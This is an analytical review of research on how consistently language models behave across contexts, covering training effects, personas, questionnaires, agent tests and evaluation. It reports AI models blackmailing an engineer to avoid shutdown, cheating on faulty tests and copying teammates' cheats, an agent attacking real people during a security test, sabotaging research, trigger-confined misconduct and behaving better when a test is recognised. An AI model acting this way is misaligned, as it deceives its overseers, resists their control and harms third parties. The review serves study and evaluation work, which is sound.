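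Training can also confine misconduct almost completely to prompts that contain a particular trigger. Betley and colleagues built models that were misaligned on many topics when the trigger was present, but an evaluator who never used it would have seen nothing wrong.

Some bad behaviour spreads to some settings but not others. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating in real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that if an agent rewrites tests so that its faulty programs pass, how it reports its work is a more pressing concern than its medical advice.

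Misalignment also depends on the share of bad examples in the training data. Wang and colleagues found that about 75% of the code examples had to be bad to cause it, compared with about 25% of the medical advice examples. Further training on a small number of good examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when they came from a different field. We would expect this transfer if training in both fields changes something they share.

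### When good conduct carries over

Developers would like good behaviour to spread as readily as bad behaviour did in these experiments. Anthropic's Claude 4 models fell short of this in fictional scenarios where they worked as agents, reading email and using tools. They sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues now think the main cause was that nearly all of the training examples meant to make Claude behave well were ordinary chats without tools. Those examples had been enough while people mostly used Claude for chatting, but they didn't reliably make it behave well as an agent. An evaluator who predicted Claude's conduct as an agent from its chats would have made the mistake that critics of the single-character view warn about.

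They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The rates are averages over the three tests:

| Additional training | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting temptation in scenarios like the tests | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reasoned more about ethics | About 3% |
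| Nearly three times as much of the same kind | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The weak result in the second row is striking because every example showed an assistant behaving well in nearly the same situation as the test. The advice data was much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the Assistant only gave advice, without using tools. Yet training on this data matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also improved conduct in a broader audit, which training on the examples resembling the tests did not.

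Advice about ethics was not enough by itself. The rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. They conclude that examples work better when they include good reasons for an action. This fits the explanation from character. An assistant that ignores a chance to commit blackmail may not have noticed it, so an explanation of why blackmail is wrong reveals more about its values.

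The results also show that a test can mislead when the model has been trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic used scenarios like these to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster who judged Sonnet 4.5's character by its near-zero blackmail rate would have been too optimistic. The same rate would have been much better evidence of character in a model trained only on advice.

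Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. A large enough set reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Some of the good conduct seemed tied to the Claude identity. In the test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after the new training, models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A business that gives the model another name and role may therefore get a somewhat different character from the one Anthropic trained.

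Earlier training can change the effect of later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. Models given identical examples could end up with different values if their documents differed, so the examples alone were not enough to predict which values a model would acquire.

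Reinforcement learning can also have broad benefits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models behaved better on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and the improvement persisted when testers tried to undo it.

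However, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is judging from experience and gives no rate that anyone could check. But this assessment is compatible with the successes, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data and describe the ones that worked best. Their results show what careful training can achieve, while Lindsey's assessment may better predict how a typical attempt will turn out.

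Developers often train a model on answers written by another model, called the teacher, and delete any answers that show an unwanted trait. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that this filtering often works surprisingly badly at removing the trait. They studied traits of Google's Gemini such as confusion about the date and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

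Persona selection is one of seven explanations that Engels and Nanda consider. They still don't know which examples, or which features of them, pass on the traits. Forecasters should therefore be cautious about predicting good behaviour, even if they have read all the training data and found nothing objectionable.

### Whose traits the Assistant takes up

So far the training examples have mostly shown an assistant or another AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether a chatbot also takes up traits from human characters in stories it learns to write. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for everyday advice. In most of them, both people are polite and the advice is good. In 100 (1.7%), the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful.

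Another language model then played the user in ordinary conversations about topics like cooking, money and home safety. The fine-tuned Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user turned rude, and in none when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

This is an if-then pattern like those that Mischel and Shoda found in children at summer camp. An evaluator who ran the 720 polite conversations and saw no harmful advice could calculate, treating the conversations as independent, that the true rate was very probably below 0.4%. That limit would be sound for polite users but too low by a factor of about 40 for rude ones. The Assistant can still have a single character, in this case a vindictive one that only rude users would see.

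The trigger may also explain why 1.7% of the stories was enough here, when Wang and colleagues needed about three-quarters of their code examples to be bad. A helper can give good advice to polite people and still habitually punish rude ones, so the other 98.3% of the stories don't contradict the trait.

Stories could also pass on preferences. In another experiment, researchers trained the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 on stories about a helper whose posture and movements suggested a dislike of spreadsheets. The helper never expressed this dislike in words and gave good advice about spreadsheets. After the training, the Assistant chose spreadsheet tasks less often when it had a choice, although no character in the stories had made such a decision.

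The researchers then asked which characters have the most influence. They wrote stories in which polite, accommodating helpers started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive helpers started talking about crows. After training on both, the Assistant tended to talk about bees. When a system prompt gave the model a dismissive persona, it picked up more from the dismissive characters. The researchers call this tendency to pick up more from similar characters the affinity effect.

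Training on one set of stories can change two personas of the same model in different ways. A test of the ordinary Assistant would therefore miss some of what the model had learned, and a test of the dismissive persona could mislead a forecaster about how the Assistant behaves.

The researchers think their results may conflict with the persona selection model. On a simple reading, training on an example in which the Assistant writes a story should teach the model what stories the Assistant writes. It shouldn't make the Assistant vindictive, just as writing a crime novel doesn't make the novelist a criminal. A looser version of the theory could allow for this effect if the stories change the model's predictions about helpful people in general and the Assistant counts as one of them. But the theory would have predicted the results only if someone had added that assumption before seeing them.

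Some of the resemblances would also have been hard to guess. In another experiment, the characters differed only in whether they were affiliated with an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, or a less prestigious one, such as the University of Northern Iowa. The university played no part in the plot. The Assistant picked up more quirks from the characters at elite universities and, in another version of the experiment, more moral beliefs.

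## How much a model's conduct varies between contexts

Most forecasters are predicting the behavior of a finished model, whose parameters stay the same while its instructions, tools and tasks change. Researchers have used personality questionnaires, long conversations and tests of agents carrying out tasks to measure how much a model's conduct varies between these contexts.

### Asking the model about itself

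Psychologists often describe people by the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A language model can fill in the questionnaires that measure these traits, which makes them the easiest measurement to run. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaires to six small open models before and after post-training. Post-training reduced the variation in the Big Five scores by about 40%.

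They then compared the answers of 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the models' conduct in tasks from psychology. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then received the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some carried penalties.

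The questionnaires barely predicted conduct. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model's links matched the human pattern clearly more often than chance.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable, then used logistic regression to check whether they could tell from a model's scores that it had received this instruction. Across three wordings of the instruction, each one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received it by about 37 to 81 (coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by about 0.95 to 1.4 (coefficients of about −0.05 to 0.32).

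The models described themselves differently depending on the prompt, but their conduct stayed much the same, so the changing self-descriptions don't show that the models lack a stable character. An evaluator could have predicted sycophancy under a persona fairly well by using the rate measured without it, whereas relying on the questionnaire would have led them to expect a sycophantic model. The single-character view therefore predicts better than the distribution view here, at least for how often a model changes its mind about a moral dilemma.

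### When a stated intention predicts conduct

The long debate over human consistency established that broad traits predict specific acts weakly in people too, so weak predictions for models may be due to the questionnaire. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked about particular acts, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, compared with at most 0.2 for broad traits.

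The study tested 11 models under 54 combinations of prompt, random seed, sampling temperature and questionnaire version. Each model completed the questionnaire and the task once in the same conversation and once in separate conversations. The correlations show whether, for example, a model took more risks under the conditions in which it reported riskier intentions or attitudes.

| Task | Statement and conduct, same conversation | Statement and conduct, separate conversations | Conduct in one arrangement and in the other |
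|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

"Honesty" in this table refers only to how a model reports and revises its confidence in factual answers, so the result is little help in predicting whether the model would lie to a customer.

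The Big Five scores never correlated above 0.07 with conduct on the first three tasks. The more specific questions predicted conduct about as well as they do in people, as long as the answers were still in the conversation when the task began. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model asked to evaluate a policy, such as going along with other people's opinions, tended to adopt it, so the questionnaire had partly caused the conduct it seemed to predict. For sycophancy, the link between answers and conduct disappeared when the questionnaire was in a different conversation.

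When a model's stated intention to sort names and words without bias was stronger, its answers were more stereotyped. The pattern held in separate conversations, so a forecaster who knew about it could use it to predict the answers, while one who trusted the statements would wrongly expect less stereotyping.

A correlation near zero does not prove that conduct varies a lot. If a model gave way to users in exactly 30% of cases under all 54 conditions, the questionnaire would have no variation to track, and a constant forecast of 30% would be perfect. The table's last column is better evidence about variation. It suggests that stereotyping barely responded to the questionnaire, while sycophancy depended heavily on it.

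Some models' statements about themselves were also more reliable than others'. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations (0.65 and 0.66). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −0.53 even within one conversation, so a user who had learned to trust one Claude model's account of itself would have been misled by another's.

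Giving the models detailed personas usually made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but it didn't link those reports to conduct in any of the nine models that had lost that link or never had it. For honesty, the correlation between the two in separate conversations fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A business that gives its chatbot a vivid character may therefore get a bot that describes itself consistently but behaves much as it did before.

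### Imagined places and assigned personas

Self-reports also change when the prompt describes a different setting. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to four models and two agent systems. They first gave it in neutral conditions, then with a prompt that placed the model or agent in one of six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or after one of six life events, such as a divorce or the loss of a job.

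The models' personality scores changed with location, though they hardly changed over five repetitions in neutral conditions. An evaluator who tested only in those neutral conditions would have concluded that each model had a fixed personality. In certain locations, some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores rose by as much as 10 points on a scale that goes up to 60. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by only about 2 points, but the score of AutoGen, an agent system running on the same model, fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. The parameters were identical, so the software around the model must account for the difference.

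Yu and colleagues asked the models to take the described setting into account, so some of the change is the models following instructions. A drop in reported conscientiousness is also not enough reason by itself to expect careless work, because Han and colleagues found that self-reports can change while behavior does not.

Researchers who use models to stand in for survey respondents need to know how a persona affects the answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, changed one detail of a persona at a time, such as a low or high tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's preference between two answers shifted. They tested 57 of these attributes in seven pairs of small open models, with one model in each pair from an earlier stage of training and the other from a later stage.

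Researchers used 181 questions to estimate how much training had strengthened or weakened the effect of each of a persona's attributes, then predicted the effects on 45 new questions. The simplest forecast assumed that training had multiplied every effect by the same number. In OLMo-3, where the evidence was strongest, using separate multipliers for each attribute and type of task reduced the typical error by about 4%, a small but real improvement.

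The patterns were much less useful for other pairs of models or reworded prompts. When Zhou and colleagues borrowed the multipliers from a different pair of models and adjusted only their overall strength, the forecasts were worse than those from a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. After the prompt was reworded, estimating the pattern again worked better than reusing the old one in all six pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often did no harm.

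They call persona effects "predictable without being portable". An evaluator who has worked out how a role affects one model's answers should check again after the developer rewrites the prompt or replaces the model. The old result may still be useful. With 64 new questions per attribute, the typical forecast was better if it moved away from the old pattern only as far as the new data justified (a form of partial pooling). However, starting from the old pattern had no detectable advantage over other ways of restraining the estimates.

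### Drift within a conversation

A model's persona can also change when nobody has assigned it a new one. To track such changes, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the network's average activity for each role. That activity differed mainly by how closely the role resembled the usual Assistant, with characters such as reviewers and consultants at one end and fantastical figures such as ghosts and bards at the other. The Assistant Axis is the direction in the network's activity from the average role to the default Assistant.

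Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four fields. The models stayed close to the Assistant persona when they helped with code or writing. They drifted from it when the user had emotional troubles or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. The current topic therefore seems to matter more than how far the model had already drifted. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment with Aura suggests that earlier replies can also sustain a persona. The two findings are compatible, because a user's latest message often responds to what the model has just said.

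Drift is a concern because it is associated with harmful replies. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless opening questions, then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The further a model's first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the requests. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance explained 15% to 27% of the variation. The character also mattered. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

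Deliberate attempts to change the persona had an even larger effect. When Lu and colleagues asked harmful questions plainly, the three models gave harmful replies between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time. When prompts assigned a persona likely to comply, the models did so 65% to 89% of the time. A forecaster who used the first rate to predict the second would have underestimated it by a factor of at least 14.

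Keeping the network's activity within its normal range along the axis cut harmful replies to such prompts by nearly 60%, without reducing scores on tests of ability. This suggests that distance from the Assistant helps cause the harmful replies. An evaluator can also monitor this distance in an unfamiliar conversation before anything goes wrong, but only with access to the network's internal activity.

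A model can also drift back towards the Assistant over a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models characters to play, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually behaved more as they did without a persona, and they refused more of the unsafe requests.

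The characters faded faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when users interviewed them about themselves. This fits the finding that the current topic strongly influences behavior. Practical requests bring out the Assistant, whether the model started as HAL or as itself, while intimate or philosophical ones can bring out a different persona. A forecaster should therefore consider the topic of the conversation as well as its length.

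### Agents that see each other's work

Many workplaces now have AI agents that share files. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how often such agents cheat on programming problems. One test for each problem required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks for passing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. This setup resembles the tenth context in the earlier worked example.

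Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
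| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |

The rows come from several experiments with somewhat different problems, so small differences between them may mean little. The large differences are harder to dismiss. For example, one sentence about how the system accepted code made a model that rarely cheated do so almost half the time.

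Vaid contrasts the 94% rate with a rate of 4% among agents who saw only honest work, but some of that gap could arise because certain problems were easier to cheat on. The shared record in that experiment held whatever live teammates had submitted, so agents working on those problems would have seen more cheats and also been more likely to cheat anyway. A later experiment avoided this by planting the cheats, and the rate still rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in the record to 96% with one.

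An agent might spend a third of its time seeing only the problem, a third seeing the sentence about acceptance and a third seeing an accepted cheat. If it cheats 7%, 44% and 96% of the time in those contexts, its average rate is 49% and its between-context variance is 0.133. The total variance in whether a run involves cheating is 0.49 × 0.51, or 0.25, so context accounts for 53% of it. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.73, compared with Funder and Ozer's figures of 0.36 to 0.42 for classic experiments on how situations affect people. Vaid and the psychologists who ran those experiments all chose contexts likely to make a difference.

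Agents may cheat because they take the label "accepted" as permission, or because the record shows them a method they wouldn't have found. Vaid has evidence for both. Agents copied a cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted, which points to permission. Most also copied it when the record marked it as rejected, which points to the method, since they could hardly have taken a rejection as permission.

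If permission matters most, cheating should fall when the system stops announcing that code has passed. If method matters most, cheating should fall only if the rejected cheats are also removed from the record, which Vaid has not yet tested.

#### How long the effect lasts

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were then given a second problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. This resembles the earlier example of the careless Assistant, whose invented references were a much better guide to its behavior in the rest of that conversation than in the next one.

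Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that tested one agent alone and multiplied its rate by 256 would misestimate the expected number of cheats. It would also be too confident in its estimate, because agents that copy each other tend to cheat together. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the same networks, so cheating can spread on one problem and not appear on another.

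### Lasting differences between models

So far, the variation has mostly been within one model. A forecaster may also want to know whether one model cheats more than another, and that ranking could be stable even if every model's rate changes with the context. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
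| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna cheated most in every column, but the order of the other two models changed. With no cheats in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated less often than terra, so a buyer who compared them only in that condition would probably have chosen gpt-4.1. Once a teammate had got away with cheating, gpt-4.1 cheated more often than terra. One overall score for each model would hide this change, and the order of the scores would depend on how many of the test scenarios included teammates.

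Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. If we treat the runs as independent, its true rate of cheating in that setting is very probably below 3.5%. Someone who thought of Opus 5.5 as a single honest character would have predicted almost perfectly whether it would cheat in these contexts, but the same approach would have failed badly for luna.

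That character may not extend to other tasks or to other Claude models. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Both the model and the setting were different, so it is unclear which explains the contrast. Either way, how one version behaves in one setting is weak evidence of how another version will behave in a different setting.

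Style is much more stable. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network whose members ran on five open models and had personas taken from a real network for AI agents. They rotated the models so that the same persona appeared on different ones. A program could identify the underlying model from the words in a post 92% of the time, and the persona 33% of the time.

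The model also affected how other agents responded. In simulations with four models, the model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, compared with 5.6% for the persona. In 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included gpt-oss-20b, posts from its agents attracted the most comments. This lends some support to Loi's idea that people who find a text "so Claude" are noticing something real, although comment counts don't measure how often a model cheats.

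### When a model says one thing and does another

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how dangerous new models' abilities are. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of computer security skills in July 2026 in which some agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, this happened 19 times in 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to compromise a real open-source software project and win over its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

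AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), examined why Mythos 5 did this. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said it would be harmful. The model still attacked when they replayed the scenario, and telling it that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make attacks less common.

An evaluator who used the model's moral judgements to predict its conduct would have predicted badly. Hartshorne and May drew the same distinction between schoolchildren's moral knowledge and their conduct. The AISI result also resembles the sycophancy result of Kocielnik and colleagues, in which answers in one conversation did not predict conduct in another. A model answering an ethical question has no other task, but in the middle of a long task the same considerations compete with the goal of completing it and may never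 come up.

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI as saying that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. If Mythos 5 thought the whole internet was part of an exercise, its conduct would be weaker evidence of how it treats people it knows are real. The replay counts against this explanation, but not decisively, because a model can doubt what a tester tells it.

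Anthropic investigated other security incidents involving its models and found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of the specific behaviours involved, such as biased reasoning and a willingness to probe boundaries. This suggests that narrow tests can help forecasters identify a riskier model. However, Anthropic chose which behaviours to measure after seeing the incidents. A fair trial would require choosing the tests before the next incident and then checking whether they predicted it.

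### From tests to deployment

Most people care about tests of this kind only for what they imply about deployment, when a model works for real users. AISI's agents had open access to the internet and ran with some safety filters disabled, so the number of incidents can't be used to estimate how often they would occur in ordinary use. It also can't be used to calculate a rate per attempt, unless each incident came from a different attempt. The incidents do show that the conduct is possible, and a forecaster who had assigned it almost no chance should take that seriously.

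AISI drew a similarly limited conclusion from tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 started any sabotage on its own. AISI said this was not enough to conclude that they would never do so in real conditions, partly because it had tested a limited number of scenarios. Although Mythos Preview did not start sabotage in these tests, it continued sabotage already under way at about twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6.

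#### Too few contexts

The number of contexts tested limits what an evaluator can rule out, however many times each one is run. Suppose an evaluator picks contexts at random from all those the model will encounter, runs each one often enough to learn its rate of misconduct exactly, and finds none. At the usual 95% confidence limit, the share of contexts in which the model does misbehave could still be as high as 26% after 10 contexts, 11% after 25 and 3% after 100. Evaluators rarely pick contexts at random. If they choose convenient ones, the true limits are higher, and if they choose ones likely to produce misconduct, their average rate will probably overstate the rate in ordinary use.

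It therefore pays to spread a fixed number of runs over many contexts. Consider a model that varies as much as luna did in the calculation above, and an evaluator who can afford 100 runs and wants to estimate its average rate:

| How the evaluator uses 100 runs | Typical error, model that varies like luna | Typical error, model with the same rate everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs in one context | 37 points | 5 points |
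| 20 runs in each of five contexts | 17 points | 5 points |
| One run in each of 100 contexts | 5 points | 5 points |

The squared standard error is the between-context variance divided by the number of contexts, plus the within-context variance divided by the total number of runs. Spreading the runs across more contexts does not reduce accuracy if the single-character view is right, and it prevents a very large error if that view is wrong. However, one run per context cannot identify which contexts cause problems. To find out, an evaluator can rerun the contexts where something went wrong.

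#### Models that notice the test

A test is itself a context, and a model may behave differently if it recognises one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. Evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%, while the rate in deployment will be 5%.

Improvements in test results are hard to interpret because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In AISI's replays of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have better values or be better at spotting tests, and it's impossible to tell which from the attack rate alone. Counting only runs in which the model never mentions testing would help a little, but a model can suspect a test without saying so.

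The alternative is to make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test runs that the models could not reliably tell apart from records of real deployment. Realistic tests are harder for a model to recognize, but they don't necessarily cover more situations. Even a perfectly realistic coding task gives little evidence of how a model will behave in a conversation with someone in distress.

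An evaluator with no data on how a model behaves in a new context can at least start from what other models do in similar contexts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. That finding is a better starting point for predicting how a new agent will behave on a difficult, automatically checked task than the agent's good behaviour in a chat.

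### Where one score is enough

The evidence allows a rough sorting of behaviours by how well a single score predicts them:

| Behaviour | Is one score per model a good forecast? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words | Yes, for recognising the model | The style persists under different personas |
| Stereotyped associations | Yes, if it comes from the task itself | Conduct was nearly identical with and without the questionnaire |
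| Reporting confidence in facts | Partly | The link with self-reports survives, but mainly in a few models |
| Giving way to a user's opinion | It depends on what changes | An agreeable persona hardly matters, but earlier questions in the conversation do |
| Harmful replies | Only while the model stays near the Assistant | Some personas raise the rate enormously |
| Cheating on a faulty test | For some models | Opus 5.5 was steady, while luna responded to a single sentence |
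| Attacks by agents during a task | No sign of it yet | Moral judgements given outside the task did not predict conduct |

The entry for sycophancy is the hardest for both views of a model to explain. The persona had no effect but the questionnaire did, so a forecaster would have been wrong to expect either that every change of context matters or that none does. In both experiments the researchers changed only text that came before the dilemma. A forecaster could not have predicted which change would have an effect from its size or from how much it seemed to concern the model's character.
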